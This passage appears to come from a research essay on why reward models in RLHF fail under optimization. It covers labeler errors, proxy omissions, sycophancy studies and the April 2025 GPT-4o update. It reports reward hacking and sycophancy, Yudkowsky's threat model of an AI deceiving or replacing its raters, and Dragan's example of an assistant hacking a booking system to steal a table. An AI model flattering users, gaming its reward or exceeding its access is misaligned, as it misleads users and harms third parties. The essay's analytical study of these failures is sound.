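In the first of two selection stages, people checked a small set of pairs, using search engines to verify facts and running code to see whether it worked. Language models, given similar human-checked examples as a guide, then labeled more pairs. The team trained a reward model on these labels, looked for human-checked pairs it got wrong, and found more pairs like them to label. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, software sorted the tens of millions of remaining pairs, mainly by whether their labels agreed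 with reward models from the first stage.

The table compares the results with those of two earlier open models. It shows average accuracy over seven tests and accuracy on one of them, chatbot users' votes.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average of seven tests | Chatbot users' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 70 billion | 71.6% | 64.2% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | 73.8% | 64.2% |
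| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2% | 67.6% |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3% | 70.6% |
| Skywork V2, built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8% | 77.3% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the better of the two large ones on average and on five of the seven tests, so better data made up for a fortyfold difference in size. Size still mattered among models trained on the same data. The choice of starting model also mattered, since the two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 6.5 points.

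To separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran tests on an earlier pool of 16 million pairs. They started with a reward model trained on a small, clean set. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve it, but adding curated pairs did, with the largest gains where they added the most data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the pool, outperformed the best earlier open 70-billion-parameter model.

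Random mistakes alone can't easily explain why 12 million extra pairs failed to help. The pool may have contained errors that recur in the same direction, preferences that conflict with those in the tests, or little new information. In a further experiment, the team took pairs whose labels the curators had judged wrong, swapped the winner and the loser, and added them back, and the reward model improved again. This shows that the curators were good at finding wrong labels, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right, because correcting the pairs they identified would have worked equally well if the errors had been random.

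The effort put into each label also mattered. In one test, the same annotators curated three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6 points that differences between the sets might have produced. Adding notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points. With search engines, AI assistants and a full protocol, the gain was 3.2 points. In a separate test, screening the pairs with language models but no human-checked examples added only 0.1 points, while human screening added 2.3.

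### Why accuracy stops rising

A newer type of reward model stops improving after a few thousand examples. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model to write a short list of criteria, called a rubric, for each pair of answers, and another to judge the pair by the rubric. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples and then leveled off, even with 20,000. The rubric writer gained even less from more data. An untrained judge using its rubrics averaged 85.6% over three tests when the writer had trained on 1,000 examples, and 86.0% when it had trained on 12,000.

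Liu, Yan and colleagues argue that explicit criteria leave the judge little to learn. That is plausible, because the same language model scored only 76.4% when it judged without a rubric. But a single larger model wrote the rubrics and explanations used for training, so scores may also have plateaued because the trained models had learned to imitate that larger model. The plateau therefore doesn't show that 3,000 examples are enough to learn what people want.

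A flat curve can have at least three causes, and they have different implications for whether to buy more labels.

Disagreement between labelers limits a reward model's measured accuracy even when the model correctly predicts what most of them prefer. Researchers can check for this by having several people label each test pair. If accuracy rises when the test uses the majority label, part of the apparent error was noise in the test labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler.

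When the target is biased, the reward model improves at something the test doesn't reward. Wang and colleagues had their models choose the best of 256 answers, and two automatic judges rated the choices. With more training, the models chose shorter answers. The 72-billion-parameter model peaked at 600,000 training pairs on one judge, AlpacaEval, but kept improving until 10 million on the other, Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's instructions specify concise answers, while AlpacaEval's specify only the answer people would prefer, and AlpacaEval's ratings rose with length. On AlpacaEval alone, more than nine million of the pairs would have seemed useless.

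A saturated test is so easy that it can't measure further progress. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 12 reward models with different sizes and training data. All 12 scored between 96% and 99% on the chat questions of RewardBench, a standard test, but between 58% and 73% on a set of coding questions.

Most of the shortfall in open reward models' scores on chatbot users' votes had some cause other than disagreement. Before 2025, the scores had stayed at around 60% to 64%, as they would if disagreement set a ceiling, but the best 8-billion-parameter model in the table then reached 77%.

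That higher score may not mean better judgment. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading general-purpose models as judges on the same votes. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model than any in the table, agreed with only 62.7% of the votes. The small reward model probably learned these particular voters' habits, including any preference for attractive formatting.

### Accuracy and optimization

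Even a test with perfect labels would be a poor measure of how a reward model holds up under optimization. In an earlier example, a reward model scored ordinary outputs perfectly but badly misjudged the one output in 1,000 that was strange. About one random pair in 500 would contain a strange output, and the model would get about a third of those pairs wrong, so its accuracy would be 99.9%. It would make about one mistake on a test of 2,000 pairs, yet the output it scored highest out of 100,000 would be far worse than an average one.

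Average accuracy can also hide a weakness that gets worse with scale. Stiennon and colleagues gave their reward models pairs in which one summary had an obvious fault. In one set, they added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts that told an embarrassing story without seeking advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the altered summary 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model only 25%. This improvement was useful because their heavily optimized policy often ended its garbled summaries with a similar plea. In another set, the models chose between the post's title and the same title written twice. The smaller model preferred the repetition 15% of the time, and the larger, more accurate one 42%.

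Comparisons of many reward models support the same conclusion. Liu, Zeng and colleagues plotted the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open models against their results on newer tests. Models with higher RewardBench scores generally did better on the newer tests, but those scoring over 90% didn't reliably do better than those scoring about 80%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a test and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap". It reports that its own test, designed around individual users' preferences, predicts policy quality better than other tests do.

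Lai and colleagues show that judges with similar accuracy can have very different effects on the policies trained against them. They compared two language models that judge answers in writing, one with 14 billion parameters and the other, a specialized judge, with 32 billion. The judges' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three tests. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each judge, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. With the smaller judge, the policy also kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but its performance collapsed with the larger one.

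The judges' written reasons offer a possible explanation. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is cold. A judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that bullet points make the answer easier to read. Sympathy and tidy formatting may often occur together in ordinary data, so a judge can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. An optimizer can then produce bullet points without sympathy. On HelpSteer3, a test of human preferences, 59% of the larger judge's correct verdicts came with wrong reasons, compared with 40% of the smaller judge's.

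This evidence is limited because it compares the outcomes of two judges, a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its verdict, and another language model both prepared the reference reasons and did the grading. Lai and colleagues also found that more capable models generally gave better reasons, which fits the view that scale helps. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar benefit of size. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores largely by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its answers at a stable length and did better on the Arena-Hard test.

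Higher accuracy also has some value. In the creative writing study by Raychev and colleagues, training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge on the gold judge's verdicts raised its accuracy from 60% to 83%, and the policy trained against it reached a higher peak rating than one trained against the untrained judge. But that policy's rating then fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 that the untrained judge's policy had at the end of the measured run. The extra accuracy improved the best result a developer could get by stopping in time, but it didn't prevent the decline when training continued.

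More training on labels can widen the gap between correct verdicts and sound reasons. Lai and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter judge on additional comparisons, rewarding it only for correct verdicts. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with faulty reasons rose from 40% to 47%. The same pattern held on the other two tests. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained in the same way gave faulty reasons about as often as before.

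## What a reward model learns when labelers err systematically

Lai and colleagues counted a judge's verdict as correct if it matched the labelers' choice. The fourth premise of the overfitting view is that a reward model with unlimited capacity, trained on unlimited choices like these, would give scores that reflect what people want.

Those scores depend only on how labelers vote. If a share q of them prefers answer A to answer B, the training penalty for that pair is smallest when

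score of A − score of B = log(q / (1 − q)).

The gap is 0.85 if 70% of labelers choose A and −0.85 if 30% do, regardless of which answer is better. If most labelers choose the worse answer, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will give that answer the higher reward.

### One comparison in ten

Suppose labelers see ten kinds of comparison, each between a better and a worse answer. On nine kinds, a labeler picks the better answer 70% of the time. On the tenth, the worse answer flatters the reader, and a labeler picks the better one only 30% of the time. A developer collects several independent labels for each comparison and uses the majority choice. The table shows how often the majority is right.

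| Labels per comparison | Right on the nine | Right on the tenth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 84% |
| 101 | 99.999% | 0.001% | 90% |

With 101 labels per comparison, the majority is wrong on an ordinary comparison about once in 77,000 cases and right on a flattering one equally rarely. Since flattering comparisons make up a tenth of the total, adding labels raises overall accuracy to 90% but no higher. Held-out labels don't reveal the problem, because a reward model that always predicts the majority's choice matches 70% of individual labels on both kinds of comparison.

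An accuracy of 90% would be good enough if the policy kept producing the same mix of answers, but optimization changes the mix. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are good, 45% are plainly poor, and 5% are poor but flattering. One in ten comparisons between a good answer and a poor one then involves flattery, as in the example. With unlimited labels, the reward model gives a plainly poor answer a score of 0, a good one 0.85 and a flattering one 1.69. This assumes that labelers prefer flattering answers to plainly poor ones 84% of the time, the rate implied by the Bradley-Terry formula.

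Best-of-n keeps a flattering answer whenever the n draws include one. Otherwise it keeps a good answer if there is one. The chance of keeping a good answer is therefore 0.95^n − 0.45^n. It is 50% with one draw, peaks at 77% with four, then falls to 60% with ten and 0.6% with a hundred. If labelers had recognized the better answer on the tenth comparison too, the chance would be 99.9% with ten draws and would not fall with more.

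This is the familiar rise and fall of true quality, but here it happens without estimation or approximation error. More labels make the fall more certain. A developer with one label on the tenth comparison has a 30% chance of learning the right order, and 101 labels almost eliminate that chance. A larger reward model can't help, since the scores already fit the labels.

Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty gives a similar result, turning a 70% preference among labelers into near certainty in the policy.

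### Predicting the labeler

The example assumes that labelers tend to err in the same direction on the same kind of answer. Yudkowsky argues that they do, in *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and it describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable." A model of human ratings that includes such errors predicts the ratings better than one that leaves them out, so training favors it. It also gives high scores to the situations that lead people to overrate what they see, and a system that maximizes the scores will bring those situations about.

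Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the environment rather than the optimizer, so a better training algorithm would not change it. An AI can also get high ratings by deceiving the raters or by replacing them with something that gives higher ratings. Yudkowsky therefore thinks an AI that perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the raters.

The first half of this argument is much stronger than the second. If errors are regular, a good enough predictor of ratings will reproduce them, as the tenth comparison shows. For the outcome to be fatal, training must also have made the system pursue ratings, and the system must be capable enough to reach disastrous situations that people would rate highly. Picking the best of a hundred chatbot answers can make a product very flattering, but it doesn't give the chatbot the means to replace its raters.

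John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a forum discussion that rater errors cause trouble well before that point. A network doesn't need a complete model of the rater to benefit from the rater's mistakes. It can learn them one at a time, and each one makes it a slightly better predictor of labels. Wentworth's standard example is the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, but he expects most cases to be harder to notice:

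- Raters share a false belief, so the system learns to repeat it, even if its training data contain enough information to show that it is false.
- Detailed citations impress raters who have no time to check them, so the system learns to make citations up.
- Advice sounds good but has serious costs decades later, which a rater who scores it right away can't take into account.

Developers who evaluate such a system with the same kind of raters will see steady improvement. Wentworth made this point about the garbled Reddit summaries. Human judges caught that failure because it was obvious to them, but they could not have caught one that came from their own mistakes.

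Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, illustrated the underlying choice in 2015 with two systems that learn to label videos. One predicts which label a person would assign. The other connects videos with descriptions much as a human brain does, so it shares the person's concept of an apple and does not reason about the person. The two systems give the same labels on ordinary videos but differ on a video that shows only an offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. The first may predict that people will take the money and label it an apple, while the second would not give it that label.

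The system that predicts how people label and the one that shares their concepts fit the training labels differently only where people err. If the data contain no bribes, both fit equally well, and the outcome depends on which is easier for training to find. Christiano suggested that a search for the simplest program would tend to find the first system and a search for the smallest circuit the second. If the data contain bribed labels, the first system fits better. More labels from the same people include more of their systematic mistakes, so collecting them tends to shift the evidence towards the first system.

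### Twenty noisy labels for every correct one

Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents the opposing case through Simplicia, an optimist who questions a pessimist called Doomimir. She cites evidence that networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, and asks why, if they tolerate that much error, biased ratings should cause more than a small loss of performance.

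In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labeled copies of the images to correctly labeled datasets. With a hundred random labels for every correct one, a common type of image-recognition network still identified 91% of handwritten digits correctly. On a harder set of photographs in ten categories, a much deeper network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

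Counting the labels makes the result less surprising. Suppose each image of a seven has one correct label and twenty random ones. The random labels spread evenly over the ten digits, so two of them are also "seven". The image then has three "seven" labels and two for each of the other nine digits. Although 18 of the 21 labels are wrong, "seven" is still the most common. Rolnick and colleagues explain the learning in the same way, saying that the effects of the random labels roughly cancel out while the small surplus of correct ones adds up.

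They then kept twenty noisy labels per correct one but shifted the noise towards particular wrong digits, until the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy hardly changed until the two were almost equal, so the networks tolerated systematic error only while the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one. The researchers never made a wrong label more common than the correct one, as it is on the tenth comparison.

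Preference labels also tolerate fewer errors than digit labels do. A digit has ten possible labels, so when errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the right label can win with 11 votes out of 101. A comparison has only two possible labels, so every error is a vote for the same wrong label, and the better answer needs more than half of the votes.

Another difference is that the noise in these experiments depended at most on which digit an image showed, while labelers' mistakes depend on features of the answer, such as flattery or confident phrasing, that a network can learn to recognize.

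For random errors, the experiments support the overfitting view. More data made up for more noise. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten noisy labels per correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Larger networks also did better. With a hundred noisy labels per correct one, the simplest network fell to 40% accuracy, while the best reached 91%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, 2022) shows theoretically that certain networks can tolerate noise that favors no particular wrong label, up to the information-theoretic limit.

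Readers of Davis's dialogue argued about what the digit experiment shows. One commenter stressed that the network still performed well when the errors favored easily confused digits. Wentworth replied that the correct label was always at least as common as any other, and that accuracy fell from near 90% to about 50% once a wrong label became as common as the correct one. By that logic, a network would learn the wrong answer wherever labelers usually give it, as Yudkowsky predicts. Wentworth added that the experiment was not very relevant either way.

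The commenter wasn't persuaded, because labeling many images of one digit as another is also a regular, easily described error. If Yudkowsky's argument were right, performance should get steadily worse as such errors become more common, but it barely declined.

Wentworth answered that a network trained on such data learns how often each label occurs. If 20% of the images of a 1 are labeled "7", the network will give "7" a probability of about 20% for those images. The test counts only the network's top choice, which stays correct as long as the right label is more common than any wrong one. Someone else objected that accuracy on some image sets declined earlier than this account predicts. A shortage of data could explain the early decline, since Rolnick and colleagues found that networks reached similar accuracy at every noise level when they had enough correct labels.

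Wentworth's explanation is better, and it matches the formula for the score gap. It also shows why the digit test would understate the problem in RLHF. Errors by a minority of labelers don't change a classifier's top choice, but they do change a reward model's scores. If 20% of labelers wrongly prefer a flattering answer, it scores higher than an equally poor answer that only 5% prefer. The optimizer will then favor the flattering answer whenever a good one isn't available.

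The same discussion also covered an OpenAI experiment in which a small model (the teacher) labeled training data for a larger one (the student). The labels contained a real model's mistakes instead of artificial noise, and larger students still improved on their teacher. Wentworth estimated from the published graphs that, on language tasks, the teacher was right about 60% of the time, and the student agreed with about 90% of the teacher's correct labels and about 70% of its wrong ones. By these estimates, the student was wrong on 34 of every 100 questions, and on 28 of those 34 it gave the same wrong answer as the teacher.

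Some of the 28 points may come from questions that are hard for both models rather than from imitation, as another commenter noted, because the student would have missed some of these even with correct labels. In the graphs, students much larger than their teacher also repeated its mistakes less often. But students copied errors heavily when the errors were easy to predict, according to an appendix to the same study. Larger models can therefore help or harm, since they are better both at avoiding mistakes that follow no simple pattern and at learning the regular ones that Yudkowsky describes.

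### What pretraining favors

Simplicia's second argument is about how networks generalize. In one well-studied experiment, researchers train a small network on some of the sums in clock arithmetic, where 10 plus 5 makes 3. Countless functions fit those sums and get the rest wrong, yet the network learns a method that works for all of them. Something in the way networks learn favors the intended solution. Doomimir accepts this for arithmetic but denies that it will work for "goodness". He is interrupted before he can present his evidence.

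In the forum discussion, Simplicia's side extended the argument to language models, which acquire most of their abilities from predicting text before anyone rates their outputs. A model trained on much of the internet already has a concept of an honest or helpful answer, and a modest number of ratings may be enough to select it. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. In Christiano's terms, pretraining gives the second system an early advantage.

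Pretraining also gives the first system a head start, as Wentworth pointed out. The internet is full of information about what people fall for, so a pretrained model can predict raters' mistakes more easily than one trained from scratch. The KL penalty mainly discourages text that is very unlikely under the starting model, and flattery is common on the internet. In the earlier example, the policy could give only flattering answers at a KL divergence of just log 20, or about 3 nats, from the starting model.

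In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind said that a decade ago she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that anyone cared about it. Today's language models know this, but she now worries that developers optimize a reward model fitted to human feedback instead of using that knowledge. Nobody has a reliable way to extract what a language model knows about people's wishes and train on it. Asking the model is promising, but Dragan showed a model reversing its answer to a moral question when she stopped asking for an explanation.

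A larger pretrained model is more likely to contain both the intended concept and an accurate picture of the labelers. The labels influence which of the two the reward model uses. With few labels, it may use the intended concept because that concept is simple and the pretrained model already contains it. As labels accumulate, every systematic mistake among them pushes the reward model toward predicting the labeler. One participant in the discussion expected that developers could keep performance from falling as models grow by stopping training before the model learned the errors. Performance would then plateau, because stopping early also limits what the model learns about the task.

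If this is right, a developer could have too many labels, which the overfitting view doesn't allow for. But the argument is mostly theoretical, and only measurement can show whether large systems learn their raters' errors, for example by telling people what they want to hear.

### Attributes the labeler can't see

A labeler who judges the visible facts correctly can still approve a bad result. In another of Dragan's examples, a user asks an AI system to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The system hacks the booking software and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Every user who saw only the reservation would do the same, so a million such labels would all reward the hack.

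*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a proxy leaves out something people care about. The paper describes the state of the world as a list of attributes, and people are better off when any of them increases. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, though it may value those exactly as people do.

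Their first theorem states that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

Their main illustration is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can't add up to more than 100 because resources are limited. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

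For example, suppose no attribute can fall below zero. The site starts with 2 points each of revenue and engagement and 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 17.6. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, total value rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Over the whole shift, the proxy score rises from 4 to 14.1.

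The loss in this example is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. The second condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. As the proxy's attributes grow, people care less about increasing them further and more about what they are losing. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level.

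This model involves no learning, so its result holds even for a reward model trained on unlimited data. Labels from people who can't observe an attribute contain no direct information about it. At most, they reflect it through a visible feature that usually accompanies it, and optimization can break that correlation.

A reply on the Alignment Forum challenged that last step. The theorem lets the system vary each attribute freely within the limit on resources, but real attributes tend to rise and fall together. It is hard to improve a site's revenue and engagement for long while its community falls apart. A real system also chooses among actions that each affect many attributes at once. Separating the attributes takes skill, and the more of them a proxy includes, the more skill it takes to separate the rest. At any level of capability, a proxy can therefore contain some error without doing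 much harm. The post describes a race in which learned proxies become more accurate while the amount of tolerable error shrinks. A commenter added that the paper assumes trade-offs, so it shows what follows from them but not how common they are.

The reply is convincing about present systems and doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes where optimization ends, not how soon it gets there. Both imply that an omission becomes more dangerous as the policy becomes more capable. A larger reward model does little to offset this. Given a full record of the restaurant booking, it might well infer that another diner lost a table, but if the users who labeled the data didn't know, training would teach it to give that fact no weight.

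Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to change the procedure. If the system can hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Otherwise, people can keep revising the proxy so that it always contains the attributes they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement over short distances, as long as the system neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than people can react. The website's designers would need some way of observing diversity and well-being, and would have to add both to the proxy by the time all four attributes reached 5.

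### Many people, one score

The last source of misspecification is differences in what labelers want, which can matter even without mistakes or hidden facts. Developers usually pool labels from many people and fit one score to all of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity.

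In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high school students on applying to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from well-off families and lose 1 point of value from reading about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Including the information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer that includes it 1.39 below the one that doesn't, and the chatbot learns to omit it.

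Unlimited labels can't correct this, because they don't record how much each person cares. If the low-income students gained only 1 point, the labels would be the same, yet including the information would now lose 0.6 points on average. No method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons there are.

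They also prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs and no restriction on the model, the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count. This measure from voting theory is the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over all the options it could face. The resulting ranking can differ from a ranking by average value even when the majority is right about every pair.

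Suppose 55% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, valuing A at 4, B at 1 and C at 0. The other 45% rank them B, C, A, valuing B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0.

| Answer | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 55% |
| B | 1.0 | 72.5% |
| C | 0.2 | 22.5% |

A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But a single score per answer can't reproduce all three pairwise votes, and the best compromise gives B the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. The rule from the digit experiments, that learning succeeds as long as the correct label is the most common, therefore doesn't always hold for reward models.

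Labelers who understood this could exploit it. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's share would drop to 45% and A would rank first.

The fourth premise holds when hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking then matches average value, under a mild condition on the shape of the distribution. The premise fails when an option matters far more to some people than to others, as the Pell Grant does. In that case, a larger reward model will learn the Borda ranking more precisely. It can do better only where the prompt provides a clue to how much the option matters, such as a student mentioning that they can't afford tuition. Labels on such prompts come mostly from the people concerned, and a larger model is more likely to detect subtle clues.

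Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to labelers. In one half of Anthropic's public data set of comparisons, labelers chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how accurately it predicted labelers' choices about helpfulness on harmless prompts.

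| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row was trained on the same labels as the one above it, but it predicted a range of possible scores for each answer. The researchers used a score near the bottom of that range. A harmful but helpful answer has a wide range because the two groups of labelers disagree about it, so using the low end lowers its score more. Scoring this way nearly halved the failures with little loss of accuracy.

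The method depends on disagreement that varies from one answer to the next, so it would not detect the flattering answer in the first example. Labelers split 70 to 30 on that comparison, as they did on the nine comparisons they got right.

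## Systematic reward errors in large trained systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear when they need correction or advice. OpenAI had plenty of feedback, since about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and it had just started using more of that feedback.

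### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates using reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and fresher training data.

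Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's usual checks did not detect the problem. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

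Users seemed to like the new model when they tried it, so the thumbs data had probably captured their immediate reactions well. But those reactions were a poor guide to what was good for them, which makes this a case of misspecification. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small change in the weights can cause such a shift. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall. At 45%, it scores 0.06 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, this change raises the optimal policy's odds of giving the flattering answer elevenfold. More clicks would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise but would not change either result.

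The episode isn't a clean test of scale, because OpenAI added a new kind of feedback instead of more of the old kind. It also changed several things at once, and its account includes no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal. A shortage of thumbs data doesn't explain what happened, though a defender of the overfitting view could fairly say that the older reward signal had been working.

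### Do labelers prefer flattery?

Researchers had long suspected that human feedback encourages sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and fitted a formula to predict the labelers' choices from these features. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, roughly as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

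Other features being equal, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether an answer won. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Each prompt had two answers, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed with the user and was the most convincing of 4,096 drafts according to a reward model. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

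The reward model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 also usually preferred the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The researchers then had it pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth.

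Sharma and colleagues point out that more feedback would be enough to improve the reward model if people preferred truthful answers. The remaining error is therefore estimation error in cases where most labelers recognize a falsehood, and misspecification in cases where most are fooled.

Approximation error explains little of this. When the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, the same reward model selected truthful answers more often. The network could already tell truthful answers from untruthful ones better than its ordinary scores suggested.

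A weakness of the regression is that users are often right, and an answer that agrees with a correct statement is not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore separates deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. Its automated grader rated how much each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority judgment of three researchers 92% of the time.

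They applied it to three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's, user votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which was collected in five countries to study differences in values. The last column of the table covers only invalid claims about morals or relationships. It shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

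| Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

People do not prefer flattery in every case. In Anthropic's data, the margin was 14.5 points on valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, and much smaller on invalid moral claims. On Chatbot Arena, the margin was largest where agreement most strongly confirmed a mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the instructions. Chatbot Arena's voters pick whichever answer they like, while Anthropic's labelers were asked to pick the more helpful one.

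This weakens the claim that human feedback generally teaches flattery, but the preference for agreement in that feedback could still have a large effect under optimization. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of Anthropic's comparisons. A reward model fitted as if agreement alone explained this result would score agreeable answers log(35.5/24.9), or 0.35 points, higher. With β = 0.05, the ideal policy would then multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by about 1,200. For Community Alignment, the factor would be about 7. These are rough upper estimates, since agreeable answers often win because they are correct.

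Not all sycophancy comes from the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training.

### Flaws that shrink with size

The best evidence for the overfitting view comes from reward models that share a training recipe but differ in size. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested several, including three of the Skywork models described earlier. They selected questions with known answers that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user, either right or wrong, and recorded how often the reward model favored it.

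| Reward model | Parameters | Favors the user's wrong answer | Favors the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork V2, built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Allen AI, built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 58% | nearly 100% |

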